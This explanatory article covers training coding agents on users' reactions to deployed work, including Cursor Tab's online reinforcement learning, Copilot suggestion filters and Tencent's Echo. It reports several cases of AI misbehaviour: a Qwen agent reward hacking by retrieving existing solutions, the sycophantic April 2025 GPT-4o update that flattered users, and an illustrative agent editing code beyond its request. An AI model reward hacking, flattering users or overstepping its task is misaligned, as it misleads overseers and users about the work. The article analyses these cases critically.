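# Training AI Agents on Their Own Deployed Work: How Accepted, Rejected and Edited Outputs Feed Back into Capability

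## How an agent's finished work becomes training data

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do tasks such as reading documents, editing code and running commands. The software around it, called the harness, provides the tools, files and instructions. People who give work to an agent may keep the result, reject it, complain about it or fix it themselves, and several companies now train their models on these reactions. They hope to create a data flywheel, in which use of a product produces data that improves the model, and the improved model brings more use. Most documented attempts come from software development, and a small code repair shows what data can be collected.

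### One bug fix and what it leaves behind

Suppose a developer runs an online shop whose invoices sometimes come out a cent too high, and asks a coding agent to fix the error. The agent finds that the code rounds every line of an invoice before adding them up, and changes it to round only the total. It also rewrites the function that exports invoices to the accounting system. It runs the project's tests, which pass, and returns a diff, a list of the lines it changed. The developer replies, "Leave the export alone. The accountants' software needs that format." The agent restores the export function. The developer accepts the rest, edits two lines by hand so that totals use exact decimal numbers, and commits the result, saving it to the project's permanent history. Three weeks later, a colleague notices that refunds no longer match and reverses part of the change.

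A trajectory is the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls, edits and results on one task. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, notes that trajectories often need 32,000 tokens (word fragments) or more. Only a few parts of this trajectory contain a judgment of the work.

| What happened | What it suggests | What it could become in training |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | The code runs and meets the written checks | A reward for the trajectory, or a practice problem built from the bug |
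| The developer complains | The agent changed more than the request called for | A negative label on the first round of work |
| The developer accepts the second version | It was good enough to use | A positive label on the second round |
| The developer edits two lines and commits | The approach was right, the number type wrong | The request paired with the committed code, as an answer to imitate |
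| A colleague reverses part of it | The fix broke something nobody had checked | A late negative label, or a new test for refunds |

These signals conflict. The tests passed on a version that the developer rejected, and the developer accepted a version that the colleague partly undid. Whoever builds the training run has to choose a verifier, which determines whether the work counts as a success. Training on the tests alone would reward the model for the export rewrite.

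The practice problem in the table's first row blurs the line between deployed work and simulated tasks, which matters later. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how to build such problems from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. The pipeline splits a merged change into the fix and its accompanying tests, restores the code to its state before the fix, and keeps the problem only if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The result is a simulated task, a training problem in a constructed environment with no real user present. The invoice bug could be turned into a simulated task in the same way. A company would then be training on something that began as deployed work but no longer looks like it, and an outsider could hardly tell whether to attribute the gain to deployed work or to simulated tasks.

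### Turning the record into a better model

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs. Here the input is the developer's request together with the code as it stood, and the output is the committed fix, including the two lines the developer wrote. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each token of that fix, given the request and the tokens before it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea at the Chinese company Tencent to the code that remains after users respond to a suggestion. The method needs a good answer to copy. If the model is trained on the whole conversation, it will learn the unwanted export rewrite along with everything else.

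Reinforcement learning can use the mistake. It makes outputs more or less likely according to a numerical reward, and nobody has to write down the right answer. Say the reward is +1 for work the developer keeps and −1 for work the developer rejects. In the common family called policy gradient methods, the update follows the average of

reward × gradient of log P(action | situation),

where the gradient is the direction in which to move the weights so that the action becomes more probable. A positive reward moves them that way and a negative one moves them back. So the rounding fix becomes likelier and the export rewrite less likely, provided the reward lands on the right part of the work. Often it doesn't. If the developer had simply thrown everything away, one −1 would have covered dozens of steps, most of them sensible.

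Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, offer a way to locate the blame. They run the model over its own earlier answer twice, once as normal and once with the user's next message added to the prompt, and compare the two probabilities for each token:

log P(token | request, user's reply, earlier tokens) − log P(token | request, earlier tokens).

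This difference is the reward for that token. When the model's context includes the complaint about the accountants' software, the tokens of the export rewrite should become much less probable, so training makes the model less likely to produce them. The probabilities of the tokens in the rounding fix should hardly change. The method relies on the model's existing ability to understand the complaint, and trains it to act accordingly before anyone complains.

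Reinforcement learning also requires fresh data, because the policy gradient formula gives an unbiased estimate only for on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain of the code editor company Cursor, explains that a model's developer therefore has to release the new version to users after every update and collect data again. In the invoice example, once the model has stopped touching export functions, old records of it doing so are of little use for training, and the logs don't include the mistakes it makes now. This is why Cursor retrains Composer, its coding agent, on live use several times a day.

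Older records still have some value. The committed invoice code is reasonable to imitate whichever model wrote the first draft, so stale data is much less of a problem for supervised fine-tuning. Kleine Buening and colleagues themselves trained on logged conversations with answers from other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and accepted that this biased the objective.

To find out whether retraining helped, companies run an A/B test, in which they randomly assign half of the users or requests, such as bug reports, to the old model and half to the new one. They then compare measures such as the acceptance rate (the share of shown suggestions that users accept) or edit persistence (whether the agent's code is still in the codebase some time later). Random assignment helps separate the effect of retraining from other changes made at the same time. If acceptance rises in a month when the company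 also rewrote the harness and signed up many beginners, someone comparing only the rates before and after would credit retraining with the whole increase.

### Where the loop can break

The loop runs from use through recording, permission, labelling, training, evaluation and release, then back to use. It can fail at any step, and some failures are hard to notice because data keep arriving.

The tasks people delegate limit what the model can learn. People give the agent work they expect it to manage, so if nobody trusts it with the payment system, there are no logs about payment systems to train on. The people who supply data may also be unusual. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to log them publicly, and cautions that these early adopters may not resemble other users.

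How to record a user's response is a design decision. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment with Continue, an open-source coding assistant that originally sent back no feedback. The RLinf developers changed it to report an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user edits something else or ten seconds pass without an acceptance. This rule records a rejection even if the user is still reading the suggestion after ten seconds. The two hand-edited lines and the later reversal in the invoice case are harder still to record because they happen outside the conversation. SWE-chat includes hand edits only because the logging tool links each session to a commit and marks every line as human or agent work.

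Then the company needs permission to train on the work. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train on interaction data from individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they opted out. The change did not apply to business and enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Data usage*, the policy page for its agent Claude Code, makes a similar distinction. Individual subscribers choose through a setting, and the company keeps the data of those who agree for five years. It does not train on code sent under commercial terms unless the customer opts in. If the online shop had bought the agent on an ordinary company plan, the entire invoice episode would be excluded at this step. Such exclusions leave a large gap in the training data, because much of the hardest and most valuable work is presumably done in commercial codebases.

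Labelling fails when the verifier rewards the wrong thing. Tests cover only part of what a person wanted, and a model trained against them learns to exploit what they miss. This is called reward hacking, which means earning reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The Qwen Team reviewed one of their models' training trajectories and found that the agent had retrieved an existing solution instead of working one out in 4.3% of them. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training on balance reinforced looking up the answer. People are imperfect verifiers too. Dong and colleagues point out that the code a developer finally commits may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick hack before a deadline.

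Even with sound labels, training can go wrong through stale data or misplaced blame, as above, or because improving one skill damages another. Evaluation is meant to catch these problems, but it failed publicly in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update used a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard evaluations looked good and users in its A/B test liked the model, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days. The company initially assessed that several changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, so the ratings were probably not the only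 cause. Still, in any loop of this kind, if users' approval is both the training reward and the test measure, behaviour that training has exaggerated will tend to score well in the test.

Releasing the retrained model completes the feedback loop, but many systems never reach that step. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) use the term "train-then-fix" for the usual practice of freezing a model at deployment and retraining it only once its performance has slipped. They argue that a system that keeps receiving a usable reward should keep learning. Fast release keeps the data on-policy but leaves less time for the sort of hands-on testing that might have stopped the GPT-4o update.

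Companies document the link from a model's release back to increased use least well. OpenAI's *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. Better models may have caused the increase, but users may equally have formed a habit or found new uses for an unchanged model.

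### Why software came first

Software is a checkable domain, meaning that its results can be judged easily and reliably. A computer can run the invoice code in seconds and compare the total with the right one. Version control, the system that stores every commit, keeps the code from before and after the agent's work and shows who changed what, so corrections are recorded without anyone filling in a form. Dong and colleagues put most weight on the user's stake in the outcome. A developer who is responsible for working software will keep correcting a flawed proposal until it is right, and in doing so writes down what the agent did not know. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's holiday ideas has less reason to correct them and can just close the window.

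The same features, however, make software easy to practise on without any users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, observe that developers can simulate a coding environment far more faithfully than, say, the physical world a robot moves in, and that the person giving the instructions is the hard part to imitate. A simulated task could have taught the agent the rounding fix. But the agent needed the developer to learn that the accountants' software required the old export format, because nothing in the code or the tests showed this. If deployment data can teach a software agent something that simulation can't, it should mostly be what a vague request meant, which changes were unwelcome, and when to stop and ask.

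### Data, revenue and labour

A popular agent can help its developer build a better successor in three ways. Its sales pay for computing power and researchers, it can write code and run experiments for the team building the next model, and its users' sessions can become training data. This section covers the third, which is easy to credit with improvements that came from the other two.

Company statements tend not to separate training on customer sessions from the other ways deployment can improve models. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists revenue, real-world feedback and a clearer view of demand as things the company gains from adoption. The feedback it describes shows where customers run into friction and "helps shape our research", which could mean training on sessions or that a manager reads complaints and picks the next project. Friar also reports that OpenAI's research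 organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes its most capable systems as driving research progress inside such laboratories. The 3.1 figure measures effort and is weak evidence of how much faster the research went. A company could have all of these benefits while strictly forbidding training on customer data, and its models would still seem to outsiders to improve with use.

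### What would show a strong loop

Rising sales and yearly improvements in models are consistent with all of these routes, so they are not enough to identify which one is at work. Evidence for a strong data loop has to start with a controlled comparison between two copies of the same model, given the same computing power and the same amount of further training. One copy is trained on deployment data and the other on the best available substitute, such as simulated tasks. An A/B test between last month's model and this month's shows that the new version is better, but not whether the improvement came from users' data or simply from more training.

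A flywheel also requires the gain to repeat over several rounds, with each improved model generating data that improve it again. Ideally, enough new users join to increase the supply of data. The first round of training on user feedback may correct easily fixed faults, such as an agent's habit of editing files nobody mentioned, but later rounds may add little.

Finally, the gain should be visible outside the product's own metrics. A completion tool can raise its acceptance rate by making no suggestions when the code gets difficult, and an agent can get fewer complaints by attempting less. Independent benchmarks guard against that, but they mostly leave out the user whose wishes the deployment data are supposed to reflect, so a fair test would probably use both benchmarks and product metrics.

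Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 on 14,000 real conversations. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. A smaller version improved on both tests but lost 1.2 points on a set of hard prompts in mathematics and coding. These results are respectable, since the benchmarks are independent of any product and the data came from ordinary use. But they compare each model with itself before the extra training, after a single round, on conversations that other models had held.

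## Cursor Tab: learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor trains its Tab model on how users respond to its suggestions. Tab predicts the next edit a programmer will make, and it runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It handles over 400 million requests a day, according to a post by Jackson and colleagues that Cursor published on 12 September 2025. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the predicted edit, and the programmer either presses Tab to accept it or carries on working. Either response gives Cursor feedback without anyone having to write a complaint or run a test.

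Tab is no longer Cursor's most popular feature. In March 2025 it had 2.5 times as many users as Cursor's agents, according to InfoQ (2026), and by April 2026 the agents had twice as many users as Tab. But Tab is still the easiest case for seeing how the training works, because the user either accepts or rejects a single suggestion.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

Some edits are unpredictable. Even a model with perfect knowledge of programming couldn't tell what a programmer will type first in an empty file, and a wrong guess distracts the programmer. So Tab has to learn when to show nothing as well as what to suggest, and Cursor trains it to do both with one reward.

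Say an accepted suggestion earns a, a rejected one costs b, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

p × a − (1 − p) × b = p × (a + b) − b.

This beats the zero for showing nothing exactly when

p > b / (a + b).

Jackson and colleagues give the example of a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, which puts the threshold at 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance then earns 0.40 × 0.75 − 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average. The threshold depends only on the ratio of a to b, so multiplying both by ten leaves it at 25%, while making them equal raises it to 50%.

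The threshold is the lowest chance of acceptance at which a suggestion is worth showing, so the overall acceptance rate should be higher than the threshold. If the chances of acceptance were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a model that followed the rule perfectly would show every suggestion above 25%, and users would accept 62.5% of those shown.

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), a study of GitHub Copilot, derives the threshold for showing a suggestion from the programmer's time. Checking a suggestion takes V seconds, whether or not it is good. Accepting it saves S seconds, the time to write the code by hand minus the time to edit the suggestion. Ignoring the delay while the model generates it, a suggestion saves time on average if p × S > V, or p > V/S. This is Cursor's rule with b = V and a = S − V. A 25% threshold therefore makes sense if, for instance,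 a suggestion takes 3 seconds to check and saves 12 when accepted.

In practice these times are hard to estimate. Mozannar and colleagues' best predictor of checking time explained only 13% of the variation, so a company more or less has to choose the threshold by judgement. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) reports that some Copilot users wanted fewer suggestions and others wanted more, and that Copilot now offers low, medium and high settings. The rival editor Windsurf has a similar control. Such a setting roughly amounts to letting each user choose b.

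### From keystrokes to a new checkpoint

Cursor uses the policy gradient formula to update the model based on the rewards. The action is now either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. With the example numbers, a rejection shifts the model's weights a third as strongly as an acceptance, in the opposite direction. Three rejections therefore cancel one acceptance, which again gives the 25% threshold. To apply the formula, Cursor needs only the probability the model gave the suggestion and a record of what the user did, not a theory of how users decide.

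It does require on-policy data, and correcting old records only partly makes up for not having it. Suppose the old model made a certain kind of suggestion 1% of the time and the updated model makes it 20% of the time. A developer could use importance sampling, which here means counting each old record of such a suggestion twenty times, but then a few chance reactions would dominate the update. Liu adds in *2. Policy Gradients*, a set of course notes, that this correction ignores how a different model also leads to different situations, in this case different code on the user's screen. Each training step therefore requires Cursor to release a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) and collect reactions to it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At its average traffic, Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests in that time, though Jackson and colleagues don't say how many of them are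 used in training.

Even at this volume, the data don't show whether users would have accepted suggestions that Tab never made. When Tab shows nothing, the reward is zero. If the model stopped making suggestions in configuration files altogether, it would get no feedback there to correct it, so its choices have to stay somewhat random. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at the software company JetBrains, which uses separate filters to hide poor suggestions. To collect unbiased data for a new filter, the researchers had to switch off the old one.

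### Fewer interruptions, about as many acceptances

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions is the number shown times the acceptance rate. If both changes are relative, it went from 1 to

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01,

so it hardly moved. Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates, but suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 30% of them, about the rate de Moor and colleagues report for JetBrains. The new model would show 790 and users would accept 38.4%. Acceptances would go from 300 to 303, and rejections from 700 to 487. The gain lay in the interruptions that users no longer had to dismiss. (Had the 28% meant percentage points, a rise from 30% to 58%, acceptances would have gone up by half, but the post's chart shows percentage improvements, which suggests the relative reading.)

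This helps someone trying to concentrate, but it is weak evidence of better coding ability. A model that knew no more about programming than before could have produced nearly the same figures by withholding its worst guesses. If it hid 21% of its suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, the acceptance rate would rise by 1/0.79 − 1, or about 27%.

No real model picks out bad suggestions that cleanly, so some of the remaining suggestions probably got better, or shorter, or came at better moments. A user who is spared a bad suggestion may also keep typing and accept a good one a few seconds later. De Moor and colleagues saw a similar effect. When they set a model to block about 20% of requests for suggestions, the number generated per user fell by only 13.8%, because users' behaviour changed and created new occasions for suggestions.

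Jackson and colleagues compare the new model only with the previous one and don't say whether anything besides the training method changed between them. They also don't report how much code users accepted or how long they kept it.

### The older method: a separate filter

Before Cursor trained the model that makes the suggestions, the usual approach was to leave that model unchanged and use a small classifier to decide when to call it. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered the Copilot extension and found a "contextual filter score", calculated from 11 features such as the programming language, the last character before the cursor and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, the extension didn't send a request to the main model. Code ending in a closing bracket scored lower than code ending in an opening one, which makes sense because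 a programmer who has just closed a bracket has probably finished something.

Mozannar and colleagues built a more elaborate filter from the Copilot usage logs of 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen 168,807 suggestions in two weeks of writing Python. The first stage uses only the code and recent behaviour, and can skip a suggestion before Copilot uses computing power to generate it. The second stage also uses the suggestion itself. In tests on past sessions, one setting hid 25.3% of the suggestions, of which users had rejected 94.7%. A stricter setting hid 52.9%, of which users had rejected 91.3%.

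Users had accepted only 22.5% of suggestions to begin with, so even a filter with those high percentages can hide a large share of the accepted ones. Out of every 100 suggestions, the stricter filter hides 4.6 that users had accepted, about a fifth of all acceptances. Multiplying the number of suggestions shown by the acceptance rate gives the number accepted, which can be used to compare the filter with Tab.

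| | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, new model against old | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot filter, milder setting | −25% | +26% | −6% |
| Copilot filter, stricter setting | −53% | +69% | −20% |

The last two columns for the filter are calculated from the shares of suggestions hidden and rejected. For the stricter setting, Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the acceptance rate rises from 22.5% to 45.6%, rather than to 38%, but they expect their figure to be an overestimate. Their formula subtracts 4.6% *of the acceptances*, when it should subtract 4.6 acceptances for every 100 suggestions shown.

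The comparison favours Tab, but it isn't entirely fair. The Copilot figures come from replaying old logs, in which hiding a suggestion can't lead to a later acceptance, and the users and base models differ. Still, one would expect Tab to do better, because a filter can only remove suggestions, while training the model can also replace a bad suggestion with a better one.

In live tests at JetBrains, De Moor and colleagues similarly found that their filters raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. The falls weren't statistically significant, with between 62 and 151 users in each group, but they appeared in all three languages. The researchers think Cursor's method could remove the need for a separate model to trigger suggestions. JetBrains still uses small filters, partly because they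 run quickly on its customers' varied hardware.

### What acceptance leaves out

A reward that treats all acceptances alike favours short suggestions. With Cursor's example numbers, a ten-line suggestion with a 50% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.25. Its first line alone, with a 90% chance, gets 0.65, although it saves far less typing. To test for this bias, Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance and used it to rank partial solutions to 164 programming problems, from the first token to the complete answer. When the prompt already contained some lines of the solution, the top-ranked partial solution lay within the first fifth of the answer for more than 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that a heavy focus on acceptance rates can favour simple, short suggestions. Cursor's actual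 reward accounts for a suggestion's size and for the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more edits there, but Jackson and colleagues don't publish its formula.

Acceptance also depends on the developer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) finds that developers who have accepted a larger share of past suggestions tend to accept more new ones. A small experiment by Mozannar and colleagues suggests that what the developer is doing at that moment matters even more. They had 21 programmers review their own sessions and label their activity at each point, such as thinking about new code or checking a suggestion. A model predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time with those labels, compared with 62% without them. Cursor's users don't label their activity, so much of what looks like feedback on the code may be noise to Tab.

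### An open reproduction, without the users

RLinf's developers rebuilt the loop in the Continue plugin. Their ten-second rule for rejections probably strengthens the bias towards short suggestions, since long ones take longer to read. They chose PPO for training, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model's probabilities. They ruled out GRPO, a popular alternative, for live use because it compares several answers to the same request, while an editor user sees and reacts to only one suggestion.

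RLinf's *Online RL for Code Completion Agent* gives instructions for running this loop with real programmers, but its published results come from a simulation because the team lacked enough live users. They used about 4,000 Python samples with a piece missing from the middle, 3,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored the completions from 0 to 10. After training, the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open model, rose from 4.532 to 6.897. A model from the same family with about twenty times as many parameters scored 6.545 without this training.

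This result is stronger evidence that the training code works than that online learning can greatly improve a small model, which is the conclusion RLinf draws. The same language model simulated the users during training and graded the test, so the small model had been trained on the grader's preferences and the larger one hadn't. In October 2025, the team was still preparing to try the loop in production.

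## Tencent's Echo: learning from the code users leave behind

When a programmer ignores one of Tab's suggestions, Cursor learns that it was unwanted, but not what the programmer wanted instead. The programmer often types the wanted code a minute later. Echo, which Dong and colleagues at Tencent published in May 2026, collects that code and trains the model to write it.

The method divides each case into three states. C0 is the agent's starting context, C1 is its proposal, and CN is the user's version of that proposal after any number of edits. Training teaches the model to produce CN directly from C0. Dong and colleagues present this as a method for all kinds of agents, but they have tested it only on code completion in Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy. There, C0 is the code before and after the cursor, and C1 is the code the model suggests inserting between them.

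### From a gap in the code to a training example

Suppose the online shop's developer is writing the invoice function from scratch and has one expression left to fill in:

```python
def invoice_total(lines):
    total = ____
    return total
```

The model suggests `sum(round(line.price, 2) for line in lines)`, which rounds each price before adding them up. The developer types `round(sum(line.price for line in lines), 2)` instead, adds `log_total(total)` on the next line, and starts editing another file.

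CodeBuddy sends requests containing the current code almost continuously as people type, so Tencent has a dense record of how each file changes. To find CN, the system uses the code before and after the cursor as anchors. While both anchors remain in the file and the cursor stays between them, it treats the gap as unfinished. Once the developer edits a different file or changes an anchor, it records the code now between the anchors as CN. Dong and colleagues call this the "Commit State", although the developer doesn't have to commit or even run the code.

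The rule needs no feedback button and works whether the developer accepts, edits or ignores the suggestion. But if a developer starts correcting a suggestion by renaming a variable three lines above it, the rename changes an anchor and the recording ends before the correction is finished.

In the example, CN contains both new lines, but the logging line was a separate thought. A larger language model, the teacher, therefore cuts CN down to what the developer needed at that moment, which may be a line, a function call or a fragment. The result should be short enough for a user to check in seconds. Here the teacher would keep only the first line. It is told not to change the code's logic, but its cuts still have a lot of influence on the model, because the length of the training examples affects the length of the model's later suggestions.

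Like Tab, the model has to learn when to suggest nothing, for instance while someone is deleting code or moving around a file, so Echo includes examples in which the correct output is empty. A language model judges from the context whether the assistant should have suggested nothing, and the pipeline discards any example where that judgement conflicts with what the user did. The pipeline also removes code with invalid syntax, inconsistent variables, passwords or personal information.

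The last step is to choose the mix of examples. With 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten non-empty ones worked best, and a larger share of empty ones made the model offer too few suggestions. Dong and colleagues also use fewer very short examples, such as closing brackets, fewer very long ones, and more of medium length. They cut back on code with high perplexity, meaning code that a language model rates as unlikely, because it often comes from pasting in a large block. But this can also cut calls to internal company functions, which Echo should teach and which have high perplexity for a model that has never seen them.

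### What the model learns from CN

Echo uses supervised fine-tuning. For each example, training reduces the loss

−Σ log P(token | code before the gap, code after the gap, earlier tokens of CN),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the shortened CN. Suppose the model expected the invoice expression to start with `sum` and gave `round` a probability of only 10%. That token adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss. A later token with a probability of 90% adds only 0.1. The push that training gives to the score of the correct token is proportional to one minus its probability, so it is nine times as strong for `round`. The model learns most at the points where the developer did something it didn't expect.

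The formula doesn't include C1, so Echo would get the same training example from a developer who had typed the line with suggestions switched off. Dong and colleagues argue that a correction contains far more information than ordinary code because it shows what the model didn't know. Their loss does concentrate on such places, but it would do so with any code the model predicted poorly. A useful control would be to train on gaps cut into Tencent's recent code, with the same shortening and the same mix. The published baseline is a model trained on "static human data", which the paper hardly describes, so fresh in-house code might explain much of the gain.

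*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to learn from edits. The first trains the model to copy the edited version, as Echo does. The other two also use C1, the original version. Preference learning makes the edited version more likely relative to C1, and the third method uses reinforcement learning to reduce the amount of editing users do.

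The choice matters when the user has only partly fixed the response. The developer's new expression rounds in the right place, but it may still use ordinary floating-point numbers where exact decimals would be safer. Copying it teaches the model to use floating-point numbers. Preference learning teaches the model only that rounding once is better than rounding every line, which is still true. Misra and colleagues prove that the best method depends on the users, the data and the model. In two test domains with simulated users, they got better results by training a model with each method and gradually favouring the model whose responses needed the least editing.

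### Acceptance rose much more than the share of code

Echo's main test was with Tencent Cloud's own developers, more than 10,000 of whom use CodeBuddy each day. Tencent started with the open model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and trained it further on 500 billion tokens of code before applying Echo. Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the AI-written share of code rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. Dong and colleagues then compared the baseline and Echo models among external users and broke down the results by programming language.

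| | Acceptance rate | Relative change | AI-written share of code | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent developers | 25.7% → 35.7% | +39% | 35.2% → 38.3% | +9% |
| External users | 25.01% → 37.55% | +50% | 36.05% → 40.58% | +13% |
| External, Python | 24.80% → 41.78% | +68% | 41.30% → 46.83% | +13% |
| External, Java | 28.59% → 38.26% | +34% | 31.84% → 38.98% | +22% |
| External, C/C++ | 25.30% → 39.35% | +56% | 47.67% → 49.03% | +3% |

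The amount of accepted code depends on the number of suggestions, their average length and the acceptance rate. If Tencent's developers produced the same total amount of code as before, the AI-written part grew by 9% while the acceptance rate grew by 39%. The number of suggestions times their average length must then have fallen by about 22% (1.09/1.39 ≈ 0.78). So the new model probably made fewer suggestions, shorter ones, or both. The empty examples and the teacher's shortening could each have that effect. Dong and colleagues don't report how many suggestions users saw. The caption of their table for external users defines an average suggestion length, but the table has no such column.

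However, the two measures may not cover the same features. According to Tencent Cloud's *Research Efficiency Metrics*, the AI-written share on CodeBuddy's dashboard includes code from chat and other AI features as well as completions. If the Echo results use that definition, the share may understate the gain in accepted completions. But assuming the other features contributed as much as before, accepted completions could have grown by the full 39% only if they made up less than a quarter of the AI-written code at the start.

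Echo's results are still better than those de Moor and colleagues got from filters, which raised the acceptance rate by about as much but didn't raise the share of code that came from completions. Echo raised that share in every language reported. It rose by more than a fifth in Java but barely rose in C and C++, even though the acceptance rate there rose by more than half.

Neither measure shows whether developers kept the code. On Tencent Cloud's dashboard, ten lines that a developer adds and then deletes still count as ten new lines. Echo learns from the code developers leave behind, but its published results don't show whether they keep its suggestions for longer. GitHub measures this more directly by counting the accepted characters that users keep. It reported 20% more retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate for an updated Copilot completion model.

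### Five months of changes

During the five months, Dong and colleagues kept improving how they extracted, shortened, checked and mixed the examples, while the main dataset stayed at 50,000. The rising curve therefore mostly reflects better data preparation rather than a self-reinforcing cycle of deployment and training.

The curve also lacks a control group from the same period. The team used A/B tests to help choose the mix of examples but didn't publish the results. Other product changes could have affected acceptance too. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the editor no longer repeated ignored suggestions in a different form. Users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions, although the model stayed the same.

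The external comparison is stronger evidence because it is between two specific models, but Dong and colleagues don't report how many people used each one or whether Tencent assigned the models at random. The acceptance rate rose by 12.5 percentage points among external users, compared with 10 inside Tencent, though differences in how the two versions record use make the exact figures hard to compare. The paper reasonably concludes that the model had not just learned the habits of Tencent's staff.

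This result fits less well with the paper's argument that Echo is valuable because it captures unpublished knowledge from inside companies, since external users have little use for Tencent's internal functions. The model more likely learned general habits, such as how much code to offer and where to stop. That would also help explain why so few examples were enough.

### How far the gains scale

Dong and colleagues trained on between 30,000 and 200,000 Python examples to see whether more data would help. The score rose with the number of examples, apart from some outliers that they attribute to unstable training. They conclude that performance improves without levelling off, and that a company with such data can build a lasting lead over its competitors.

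They scored answers with BLEU, which measures how many words and short sequences of words an answer shares with a reference answer. This can be badly misleading on code. If every word and symbol counts as a token, the two invoice expressions contain the same 15 tokens in a different order and share 11 of their 14 pairs of neighbouring tokens. Yet one expression contains the rounding error and the other fixes it. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) found the same weakness when a model translated compiled programs back into a higher-level form. Programs that scored above 0.9 often failed the correctness test, and programs that scored below 0.7 often passed.

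Even a better offline score might not predict what users will do. Gong and colleagues compared offline scores with live results for 20 versions of Copilot's model, and none of the correlations they show was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One of their benchmarks ran unit tests on the completed code, and its scores were also only weakly related to the number of characters users kept. Dong and colleagues themselves regard standard coding benchmarks as a poor guide to practical value, so it is odd that their boldest claim rests on an offline score, although their test set did come from real use.

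The range of the test is also too narrow to rule out a ceiling. If the distance to a ceiling shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, going from 30,000 to 200,000 would close 61% of the remaining distance, and the score would still rise at every step. Dong and colleagues tested only one size of model, and a larger one may already be able to do much of what the 6.7-billion-parameter model learned to do.

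Dong and colleagues say a shortage of GPUs limited their scaling test to Python. The experiment did not lack users. At 273 requests per person, CodeBuddy's internal users send about 2.7 million requests a day, so the 50,000 examples correspond to less than 2% of one day's requests, although many requests concern the same gap and the filters remove others. A company short of GPUs would gain little training data from attracting more users until it could process the data it already had.

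### Second thoughts and quick fixes

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) tracked what 1,141 users of a coding extension did with completions after accepting them. The users abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes. They mostly either kept a completion nearly whole or removed it, and in 36% of cases they had added less than 5% of the final code. These results give reason to doubt that developers typically correct a suggestion until it is right.

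If a developer keeps C1 almost unchanged, Echo trains the model to repeat what it already wrote, including any mistake the developer missed. If the developer deletes C1 and starts again, CN is ordinary human code. Echo relies on developers patiently correcting C1, which falls between these cases and may be fairly rare, though Tencent's developers could behave differently.

The code editor company Zed tried a similar signal but trusts it less. Kunkle (2026) explains in *How We Built Zeta2* that Zed records a region of code once the user has left it alone for ten seconds. The result is noisy, because the user may have changed their mind or an agent may have rewritten the whole region. So Zed has its own model make about 50 predictions from the original context and compares them with the final code. If all of them are far off, the example is probably noise, and if one is nearly identical, there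 is little left to learn. The examples in between are the most useful. Even then, Zed generally trains on the closest prediction, not on the user's code. This keeps out changes that nobody could have foreseen, but it also means that the model, unlike Echo's, never copies an answer it couldn't have produced in 50 attempts.

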